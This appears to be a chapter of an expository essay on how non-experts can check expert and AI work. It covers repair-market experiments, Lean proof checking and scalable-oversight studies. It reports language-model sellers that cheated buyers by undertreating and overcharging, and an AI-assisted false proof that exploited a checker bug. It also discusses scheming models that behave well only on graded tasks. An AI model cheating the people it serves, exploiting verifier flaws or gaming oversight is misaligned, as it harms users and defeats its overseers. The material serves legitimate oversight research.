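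**With neither rule**, a selfish seller always provides the small treatment and charges for the big one. The small treatment solves half of the problems, so the buyer can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5 points minus the higher price. Prices are whole numbers, so she does better than the 1.6 points she gets without trading only if that price is 3 or less. But at a price of 3 the seller earns 3 − 2 = 1 point and would rather not trade, so in theory the market collapses.

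**Under liability**, the seller has to solve the problem but can still charge the higher price for the small treatment. If that price is 8, the buyer always gets 10 − 8 = 2 points and agrees to trade. The seller's cost averages 4 points, leaving an average profit of 4. The buyer pays too much whenever she has a small problem, but she always gets the treatment she needs.

**Under verifiability**, the seller has to charge for the treatment actually provided, but can still provide the wrong one. The solution is to set prices that earn the same profit on both treatments. With prices of 6 and 10, the seller earns 4 points either way and has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. The buyer pays 8 on average and again ends up with 2 points. If the prices were 6 and 8, the seller would earn 4 points from the small treatment and only 2 from the big one, so a selfish seller would always provide the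 small one. The buyer would then lose a point on average, even though these prices are lower.

Dulleck and colleagues tested this with students who played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. The table gives the results for the version in which the computer matched each buyer with one seller and buyers could not recognize sellers from earlier rounds. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved.

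| Rule | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |

Verifiability failed because sellers rarely set prices that would have made them honest. Only about 4% of offers gave the seller the same profit on both treatments, and about 95% gave more on the small one. The most common offer was 6 for the small treatment and 8 for the large one, which would have divided the gains equally if every seller had been honest. Buyers had to compare the prices with the seller's costs to see which treatment the seller had an incentive to provide. The students knew those costs, but a car owner usually does not. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that garages come closer to equal profits when they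 charge the same hourly rate for every job and use standard times for each repair.

Even without liability or verifiability, 27% of sellers were unselfish enough to provide the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Letting buyers recognize sellers from earlier rounds cut overcharging from 88% to 62% and raised trade from 45% to 63%, but it did not significantly improve efficiency. Letting buyers choose among four sellers lowered prices, but without either rule, sellers still undertreated 73% of the buyers with a big problem. Liability worked much better because the buyer did not have to understand the seller's incentives or judge the treatment.

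### Language models as buyers and sellers

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, in one-round versions of the same market, each with four buyers and four sellers. When the model played every role, all buyers traded if sellers were liable and none did otherwise. Without liability, about two-thirds of human buyers traded with human sellers, and roughly 70% of those sellers planned to treat every buyer honestly.

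Erlei also instructed the model to earn as much as possible for the person it represented, then had people buy from it. With neither rule, 44–50% of buyers traded with the model, compared with 66% when the sellers were human. The buyers were right to be wary, because the model always provided the small treatment and charged the higher price. Under liability, people were as willing to buy from the model as from human sellers.

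In one version, Erlei gave the model 300 examples of the prices human buyers had seen and the sellers they had chosen. Under verifiability, the model set prices of 4 and 8, which earned it 2 points on either treatment. Buyers found this as attractive as the human sellers' offers, and 67% of them traded. But the model still gave everyone the small treatment, although it would have earned just as much by treating them honestly. Equal profits were therefore not a sign of honesty in this model, though they had been a fairly good one when people set the prices.

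The same thing could happen with friendliness. If friendly repair shops are more honest, that is because the same people tend to be both. A developer can train a model to be friendly to everyone, whatever else it does, so a user should not assume that a friendly AI agent is as reliable as a friendly technician.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, in every role. In one-round markets, sellers with no stated goal planned to cheat whenever they could, as did sellers told to maximize their own earnings. Most of the cheating disappeared when the researchers told sellers to care only about fairness, or only about the combined earnings of buyer and seller. The goal was a single sentence in the sellers' instructions, which buyers could not see.

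In markets lasting 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and nearly all the buyers began to trade. But they paid attention to how low the prices were rather than to which treatment earned the seller more, and sellers without a social goal went on cheating. In one set of markets where the sellers were selfish and buyers could recognize them from earlier rounds, the four buyers together earned an average of $55, although they could have earned $102 by never trading. The students in 2011 also lost out by trading when sellers were not liable, but they became more cautious after being undertreated. They traded in 57% of the rounds that followed good treatment and 32% of those that followed undertreatment.

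Being able to recognize sellers sometimes helped the model's buyers, raising their combined earnings from $103 to $184 when the sellers had no stated goal. Verifiability also had mixed effects. Rules that help human buyers may therefore do little for someone who has an AI agent buy for them, unless the agent can work out what the seller has to gain.

The results suggest that buyers should care about what the seller's owner has told it to do. They do not show that an ordinary AI assistant would cheat the person using it, because the researchers told the models to pretend to be participants in a game and to find a strategy. Even the sellers with no stated goal therefore had some encouragement to compete. Newer models may also behave differently.

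Erlei tested whether showing buyers a model's goal would help. Human sellers could hand their decisions to a model and choose its goal, and many chose to maximize the combined earnings of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the goal, these sellers took business from the selfish ones, and the markets became more efficient than those with only human sellers. These gains disappeared when the goal was hidden. Buyers in the experiment were guaranteed that the goal they saw was real, but a shop owner who reads a company's description of its coding agent has no such guarantee.

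### Harder faults and unclear responsibility

Kerschbamer and colleagues chose an easy fault to study dishonesty rather than incompetence. Nearly every shop fixed it, so the results are little help in judging whether customers can use reviews or prices to identify a technician who can find a difficult one. The aunt with the router has a nephew who doesn't want to cheat her, but she needs to know whether he can find such a fault. With a harder fault, a customer's wrong guess could also mislead an honest technician, and a higher bill might reflect real work.

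The fault was also visible, since anyone could see whether the laptop started. It is an open question whether shops with good reviews are also more careful about faults customers never see.

Price is an imperfect measure of honesty too. One shop that received no guess or limit charged nothing, perhaps as a favor or to win a customer. A high price can reflect rent or wages, which the researchers could only partly take into account, and a low price does not show that the technician left the customer's private files alone. Claims of unneeded work are better evidence of dishonesty, because the researchers knew the main boards were sound. However, only 15 of the 117 shops made such claims.

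Liability had the clearest benefit in the laboratory, where the software prevented liable sellers from undertreating anyone. Outside the laboratory, liability usually applies after the damage, and someone has to prove what went wrong. Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that a patient knows whether a persistent headache has gone, but a court would find this very hard to verify.

Using an AI agent adds the problem of deciding who is responsible for mistakes. Suppose a coding agent builds a booking page for a small shop, and the page later exposes customers' addresses. The fault might lie with the company that trained the model, the firm that built the coding tool around it, or the owner who wrote the request and approved the result, and each could blame the others. The agent has no money to pay damages, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company.

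A seller could settle this in advance by promising to pay for certain failures, whoever caused them. The owner could fairly easily use such a warranty if the booking page stopped taking bookings. To claim for the exposed addresses, the owner would first have to learn about the leak, then find someone who could read the code to show that the agent had caused it.

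## Audits by someone or something that can read the work

A network engineer could find both faults in the aunt's router by comparing its settings with those of a safe router. This would be an audit, in which someone or something able to read the work, or a record of it, checks it against a standard. The aunt could open the same settings, but she could not audit the router, because she does not know what they mean or what they should be.

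The engineer reads the remote access setting itself, so she does not have to rely on a verification cue such as working Wi-Fi. She can still be wrong if her standard leaves something out, or if she trusts a false record, such as a note from the nephew saying he had installed the update.

### Watching someone work

The aunt could instead have stood behind her nephew while he worked, although some helpers resent this. An engineer watching the same screens would have noticed that the nephew never opened the remote access page, but the aunt would have missed this because she did not know the page existed.

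There is little direct evidence on what customers learn by watching a repair, but one survey suggests they would find it hard to judge what they saw. In *No Privacy in the Electronics Repair Industry*, Ceci, Stegman and Khan (2022) report that, of 46 people whom a repairer had asked to reveal or remove their password, 26 were unsure whether the repair required it. Someone who cannot tell whether a technician needs the password will also struggle to judge what the technician does after logging in.

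Watching a repair is more useful when the customer knows the rule. She does not need to understand sound drivers to object when a technician opens her holiday photos. Her presence may also deter him, even if she can't follow the repair. Six of the 30 people Ceci and colleagues interviewed wanted repairs done in front of the customer, but most shops in the study kept the laptop overnight.

### Sixteen laptop repairs

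Ceci and colleagues audited what technicians did when the customer was away. They first took laptops to 11 Canadian repair providers for a new battery, which only requires removing the back of the machine. Ten asked for the login password. When the researchers asked how the shops kept technicians out of personal files, one employee said it was "an honour system", as the researcher remembered it.

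In late 2021 the researchers tested this with new Windows laptops whose audio driver, the software that runs the speakers, they had disabled. This fault is cheap to fix, and the repair does not require opening any of the customer's files. They set up three laptops to look like a man's and three to look like a woman's. Each had email and gaming accounts, several weeks of browsing history, documents, photos and a cryptocurrency wallet. The photos included revealing pictures without nudity, used with permission from two people who had posted them on Reddit. A hidden program captured the screen at every mouse click and recorded what the technician typed, while Windows logged which files the technician opened.

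| Provider | Visits | Usable logs | Looked at private data | Copied private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National chains | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Regional chains | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Local shops | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Technicians at six of the 16 providers looked at private data, and two of the six copied some of it to another device. Both copied the revealing pictures, and one also copied a file containing passwords. Some reports give different totals. Schneier's *Computer Repair Technicians Are Stealing Your Data* quotes an article that mentions 12 shops, the number with usable logs. Two of the remaining four providers fixed the laptop while the researcher waited, and the researchers could not recover the logs from the other two. One of those two said it had run a disk cleanup and installed antivirus software to remove "multiple viruses", although the laptop had none.

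Of the six technicians who snooped, three then cleared the list of recently opened files. Ceci and colleagues say another avoided leaving evidence by enlarging thumbnails instead of opening the pictures. A customer who checked the list would have found nothing suspicious. Of the 30 people interviewed about their own repairs, 25 had seen no sign of a privacy violation and the other five did not know how to look for one.

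With only one visit to each branch or shop, the study cannot show how often any of them does this, but it does show how much an audit depends on a good record. The interviewees liked the idea of having such a record themselves, and 28 of the 30 thought a log of the technician's steps would be effective or very effective at protecting their data. One had already suggested an "audit page" listing what the technician opened and why.

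This is a rare case in which a lay principal could do the audit herself, because the log is mostly screenshots and she knows which of her files are private. She could not tell from the screenshots whether the technician had repaired the driver properly. Any tampering with the log also has to be detectable, and logging is impossible on a laptop that will not start.

### What good ratings can miss

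Twelve of the 30 interviewees said reputation was one of their main reasons for choosing a repairer, and one said they trusted a shop because of its Google reviews. All the local shops in the experiment had at least 3.5 stars on Google Maps. Technicians at three of the five shops with usable logs still snooped, so a good rating did not guarantee privacy.

But the study cannot show that ratings give no protection at all. The researchers excluded local shops with poor ratings, so they could not test whether those shops snoop more than well-rated ones. Five shops is also a very small sample. Even if they were chosen at random from well-rated shops, the true share that snoop could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

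There is still reason to expect ratings to be a weaker guide to privacy than to price, which was lower at the better-rated shops in Berlin. Customers know what they paid, but snooping can directly affect a review only if they discover it. Any other connection has to be indirect, such as through an owner who both bills honestly and supervises the staff. Even then, a rating covers the whole shop, while snooping may depend on which technician is alone with the laptop.

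Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of shops that bill honestly have good ratings, compared with 50% of shops that pad their bills. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so a good rating is some evidence of honest billing. If 70% of shops have good ratings whether or not they snoop, the ratio for privacy is 1, and a good rating is no evidence that a shop respects privacy. Ceci and colleagues think customers often miss this difference and trust a shop with their data because it is known for competent repairs.

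### Auditing the people who approve AI research

AI companies have plenty of people who can read code, but those people may approve work they have not understood. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research to test how well they understand it, rather than testing the work itself.

The auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and study it before telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram, and run it like an oral exam with a time limit of perhaps 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to answer questions. The team needs to understand the design, the software's behavior and the research process thoroughly, and to be familiar with the results. It does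 not have to explain model behavior that the field does not yet understand. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the team must stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on it, until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything and require the company to withdraw affected releases. If the team does not meet the auditors in time, the company must impose the same pause as for a failure.

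The auditors could check only a sample. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the probability that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss one badly understood change.

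Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for code with traceable AI use and to 46% for other code. These figures exclude accounts that submit changes in bulk. Each line got less attention, but the typical regular contributor was also submitting almost three times as much code by then, so the rate would have fallen about this far even if reviewers had written as many comments as before.

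No company has tried comprehension audits yet, and the grading rules are untested. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may also hesitate to fail it. A pass would show that somebody understands the work, which makes errors easier to find but does not rule them out. Auditors need about as much expertise as the team they audit, so the proposal could help the public rely on an AI company but offers little to a shop owner whose coding agent has built a booking page. An audit might have helped with the router, though, because an engineer who asked the nephew how he knew the update had installed would have learned that he had only pressed the button.

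### A proof too long to read

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes audit every step of a proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed.

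The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, a person would need about 16 years to read it. A relatively small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, a few basic assumptions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The kernel does not have to judge whether the idea behind the proof is plausible, and it checks the last step as thoroughly as the first.

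The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The 17 million lines compile, meaning that Lean can process all of them without errors.
3. The theorem that they prove is exactly that formal statement.
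4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of these checkers, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose AI had helped find the proof. This connection isn't a concern because dozens of people compiled the proof themselves, so no one had to take the agent's word for the result.

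A machine check does not make people understand the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, but the draft still relies on 13 hypotheses it does not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew the Riemann hypothesis was true before they had a full account of why. That would be a serious gap by the standard of a comprehension audit.

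A Lean check also does not show that an accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not match the company's written proof. An AI that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until the checker accepts it. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but the written proof may not correctly explain why.

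### What people still have to read

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. A short Lean statement that appears to express this is false because it lets a, b and c be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

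This mistake would probably come to light, because a sound checker would reject any proof of the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes one involving the theorem that a continuous function reaches a highest value on any nonempty compact set, such as a closed interval. The correct version requires one point where the function is at least as high as it is everywhere else. If the author swaps the order of "there is a point" and "for every point", the statement requires only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because the two can be the same point. A computer would accept the proof, and a reader might think it had checked the intended theorem.

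The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described such a statement 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody had tailored it to the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's version.

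The release also proved a generalized hypothesis, for which it supplied its own formal statements. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a person has to read only about twenty lines to judge everything the release states. Small details in those lines matter, though. In two of the statements, replacing a "less than" sign with "less than or equal to" would make the statement false, because it would then include zeros that exist but lie off the critical line.

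Other formal statements are harder to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

A short statement can also depend on long definitions. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding exactly what it proved requires reading around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked the ones for the most unusual groups. AI review may not be enough either. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the theory of machine learning, reports that three incorrect statements survived several rounds of review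 by the AI that wrote them, until a person found the errors by constructing counterexamples.

### Whether the checker is sound

A checker is sound if it never accepts work that fails the standard. Lean's kernel turned out to be unsound in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved math problem, and the kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues posted a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

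A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. Kumar thought the combination of bugs was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Two checkers that each miss one false proof in a thousand will both miss only one in a million if their errors are independent, but this calculation does not apply to an AI that searches for a proof both will accept.

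Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that extra checkers are worthwhile. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers this doubt by reporting that an AI tool at OpenAI had found several more errors in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. However, these errors came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from proofs that people had wrongly accepted.

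By October the developers had a better remedy, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof that it is consistent (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision. Users still have to trust the set theory that the proof assumes and the software that turns con-leche into a working program. They can rely less on that software by also running a version written in another programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

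In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. Even so, the Collatz case shows why a principal should want a checker that can withstand an agent looking for mistakes in it.

### Checking the router against a specification

Machine checking lets people read a short list of conditions the work must meet, called a specification, instead of the work itself. The argument for this is easiest to state with three sets. Let G be all results good enough for the principal, S all results that meet the specification, and A all results the checker accepts.

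- If the specification is complete, everything that meets it is good enough: S ⊆ G.
- If the checker is sound, everything it accepts meets the specification: A ⊆ S.

It follows that A ⊆ G, so the principal can safely accept any work that passes, even if she hasn't read it. But she must be able to read the specification or have it from someone she trusts, because otherwise she cannot know that it is complete.

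Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, makes a similar case for software. People would approve the main decisions and the rules for how parts of a system work together, and automatic checks would compare every change with them. The paper supports this with a simple model of changes that rest on outdated information. Suppose an agent makes r changes a day, people can review c of them, and a reviewer catches a share d of the outdated ones. Each change relies on k recorded facts, and each fact is out of date with probability s. When r is at least c, the number of outdated changes that escape review each day is:

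[1 − (1 − s)ᵏ] × (r − cd)

Gholinejad's illustrative values are s = 0.05, k = 5 and d = 0.8. Suppose people can review ten changes a day. If the agent makes ten, about 0.45 escape. If it makes 100, almost 21 escape, which is 46 times as many. Some of these changes would be harmless. Gholinejad is promoting a tool built on this idea and reports no measurements of how well it works.

The aunt could specify that her router should provide Wi-Fi in every room, require a password, and run the latest software. A sound checker would have caught the failed update, even though her nephew believed he had installed it. But it would have passed the router with remote access switched on, because her specification did not require it to be off. She did not know enough about routers to include that requirement, which is also why she could not judge the work herself. Mathematicians can agree on what the Riemann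 hypothesis means before anyone proves it, but no list of what makes a router secure is final, because attackers keep finding new flaws.

A list written by network engineers would be more complete but harder for her to read. She could understand "nobody outside the house can open the login page", but perhaps not a line about encryption standards. Someone would also have to turn each line into an exact test. If they tested only whether the login page has a password, the router would pass even though strangers could still reach the page and guess the password. The test would be correct but too weak, like the theorem with its order reversed.

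The checker could be wrong too. A program that read the nephew's notes would report that he had updated the software. One that read the version from the router but compared it with a two-year-old list would make the same mistake. Gholinejad points out that an automatic check cannot detect that its own record is out of date unless something else has flagged it. Such records do go out of date. Gholinejad found that in the typical file that briefs coding agents about a popular software project and names locations within it, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist.

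Unlike a proved theorem, a router can also change after the audit. Someone could switch remote access back on the next day, so the checker would have to run regularly. Even with an expert list and regular checks, the aunt would still be trusting people whose work she cannot judge. But thousands of other households could use the same list, and any engineer who noticed a missing line could point it out, while nobody except her nephew is likely to look at the settings on her router.

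## Helping a non-expert check a more capable model

A checklist written by engineers protects the aunt only against faults that engineers have already thought of. AI researchers need a more general method because they want people to supervise models on work those people could not do themselves. Many hope this is possible because checking work is often easier than doing it.

A sudoku is easier to check than to solve. Solving one can take an hour of trying numbers, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by looking along the rows, columns and boxes. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses this example along with a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though a person can quickly check that it works. The website is a less convincing example because trying it out reveals little about its security.

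### Why checking might be enough

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Judging a finished piece of work takes less skill than producing it.
2. The difference is large enough that a person who could not do the work can still judge it, alone or with help.
3. That person's judgment covers every property of the work that matters.
4. The person can reject or correct bad work before it does serious harm.
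5. People can therefore safely use work from models that are more capable than they are.

Many everyday examples suggest that judging work takes less skill than doing it. Reviewing a scientific paper is quicker than writing one, and investigators often uncover a fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

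NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is not evidence that checking is easy in general. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. For example, a beginner can write a program that stops, such as one that just prints a word, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop.

A principal can partly avoid this difficulty by refusing anything she can't follow. For example, if it isn't obvious that a program will stop, she can ask for a simpler one. This works well if the agent wants to be understood, but a deceptive agent could write a program that looks simple and hides a reason it would run forever. Security reviewers face a similar disadvantage even when the agent is honest, because they have to examine every part of a program and an attacker needs only one flaw.

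### A buyer who does not know what to look for

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano to how easy each of them thinks it is to check work. Both are researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. On Wentworth's account, Christiano thinks checking is generally easy and so expects people to be able to delegate alignment research to AI.

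Wentworth's counterexamples are the things in his house, including his keyboard, chair, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched one of them in depth, he would usually find it was worse than it should be, in a way that affected his life and would have been worth paying to fix. He did not notice the problem when he bought it, so the manufacturer had little reason to improve it. In the comments, he gives the example of a badly placed screen. He bends his neck to see it without thinking, and when his neck hurts hours later, it takes him some effort to work out why.

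Wentworth is predicting what he would find, since he does not report having researched a random sample of his belongings. One commenter who had looked into popular products had the opposite experience and mostly discovered clever features. Others objected that Wentworth had changed the subject. They argued that it is easier to tell that a chair is comfortable than to make one, so judging still takes less skill than producing.

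That objection is correct, but it does not show that the buyer can judge everything that matters. Wentworth replies in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that one property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they cannot easily verify it. A chair with a hidden flaw may still be a good purchase, but the strong signal and password on the aunt's router do not make up for a login page that strangers can reach.

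Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, describes how ignorance can spoil the relationship between client and expert. He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client wants seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

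A non-expert client may misunderstand what the expert says. He may also hire someone as confused as he is, because it takes some expertise to recognize an expert. With AI, the equivalent mistake is to train or prompt a model for behavior that only looks expert. Worst of all, the client may not realize that anything has gone wrong, so he can't improve the process in the usual way, by seeing what fails and fixing it.

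Wentworth recommends that the client learn more about the subject and expects even incomplete knowledge to help. The primary school teacher in Bucharest had such knowledge when she tested her school-trip app, since she knew how old her pupils could be. A better interface could also prevent some mistakes, but its designer would have to know which ones.

A review below Wentworth's post defends delegation by arguing that people can understand ideas they could not have invented. If they couldn't, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. The reviewer still thinks delegation would require moving one step at a time, with protections against deception that nobody yet knows how to build.

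### Judging the work and judging its source

A person who cannot fully judge a piece of work may still know something about how it came about. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and the detective doubts Bob could have invented it. A superintelligent Bob could have, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that a programmer has deliberately hidden. The review is still useful if the manager has good reason to think the programmer isn't hiding any.

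The aunt relies on a similar combination when she trusts her nephew's intentions and checks that the Wi-Fi works. Developers can look for evidence about a model by studying how it behaves on tasks that people can grade. In Carlsmith's example, physics problems come in three levels of difficulty, and people can grade only the first two. Developers could train a model on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level three. The method fails if the model is scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals), because it might behave well only on the problems people can grade.

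Carlsmith also argues that some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest. If a researcher claims to have reduced how often a model cheats, others can measure the change. Experiments and mathematics call for more judgment, but scientists have a good record of settling such questions by testing predictions and checking proofs. Conceptual work is the hardest to judge, because people can do little to check it except think about it. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the conceptual work. At first, the AI would only need to match the best human researchers, so people would not have to begin by judging superhuman work.

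He does not expect assistance to make up for every gap in knowledge. He writes that a huge team of ordinary crowd workers probably could not assess new research in string theory, even if they divided it into small pieces and listened to AIs debate it. Human experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so even they may be an uncertain standard.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about the work that is hard to judge. They argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without scheming, because many of the tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise. The nephew, similarly, believed his own report that the router was secure. A company that trusted such an assessment might release a dangerous system in good faith.

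### Sandwiching

Sandwiching experiments, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, have non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, on tasks that experts can answer reliably. The non-experts work without the experts' help, and researchers then use the experts' answers to measure how well the non-experts did. Tests on work that nobody can judge couldn't settle the argument for either side, because nobody could score the results.

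*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software. The non-experts are users who cannot fully specify the program they want or reliably check it. A model writes a requirements document for the program, and an expert who took no part in writing it evaluates the result. The aim is for non-experts to achieve nearly what an expert supervisor would.

If n is the non-experts' score without help, a their score with help and e the experts' score, the share of the gap they close is:

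(a − n) / (e − n)

If, for example, non-experts score 50% alone and 70% with help, and experts score 90%, the help closes half the gap between non-experts and experts. But the non-experts could also get 70% by copying every answer from a model that is right 70% of the time. A fair test therefore has to compare assisted non-experts with the model alone as well as with unassisted non-experts.

The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues seemed to pass this test. People chatted with an unreliable language model while answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which tests factual knowledge of many subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. They did better than people alone and better than the model alone. They had no special method beyond conversation, although some described cross-examining the model or asking it for particular facts. If such a simple approach worked,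 a more carefully designed one might do much better.

### A simpler explanation for the early success

Recchia and colleagues obtained the data from that experiment and a replication, and counted how many messages people had sent. On the factual questions, longer conversations were associated with worse answers, whereas they might have led to better ones if cross-examination was what helped.

| Messages sent, on average | Before a right answer | Before a wrong answer |
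|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (399 conversations) | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Replication (400 conversations) | 3.6 | 5.8 |

People who reset the conversation to question the model again were also less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

Suppose that people know the answers to a share k of the questions, and that the model is right on a share m of those. Following the rule raises their score above the model's by:

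k × (1 − m)

If people know 30% of the answers and the model gets two-thirds of those right, they gain ten percentage points without evaluating an argument. If a better model knows everything they know, they gain nothing.

The message counts do not prove that people used this rule. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which could produce the same pattern even if questioning the model helped. The rule also does not explain the results for the long texts, where the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy. Even so, the original result is weaker evidence than it first appeared that non-experts can catch a model's mistakes.

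### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which this rule would be of little use. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, for about seven minutes, and then estimated again. When the researchers asked the model directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right, and could not look anything up elsewhere.

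Participants got 55% of the questions right alone and 71% after talking to the model, which scored 75% by itself. By the sandwiching formula, talking to the model closed about 36% of the gap between the participants' score alone and a perfect score, while copying the model's answers would have closed 44%. Telling half the participants that they might earn a £6 bonus for a useful questioning strategy made no significant difference.

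People usually moved towards the model's answer even when that was a mistake, but they had also picked up some real evidence about when the model was wrong, so they were not simply copying it. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would have ended at 82% in the first case and 69% in the second.

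A little algebra shows why some skill was not enough. Let p be the share of questions the model gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that a person catches, and f the share of its right answers that she wrongly rejects. With two options, her score is:

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

A checker scores higher than the model only if she is more than p/(1 − p) times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, where p is the share of answers the model gets right. That threshold is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. The participants rejected 72 of the 192 wrong answers (38%), and their overall score implies that they also rejected about 103 of the 576 right ones (18%). Their ratio was therefore about 2.1, below the 3 they needed.

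Accuracy is not always the best measure of oversight, however. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, catching 72 mistakes prevents more harm than 103 false alarms cause. A shop owner might reasonably delay several sound booking pages to avoid publishing one that exposes her customers' addresses. But this works only if she has a better response to a rejected page than asking for another and judging it the same way.

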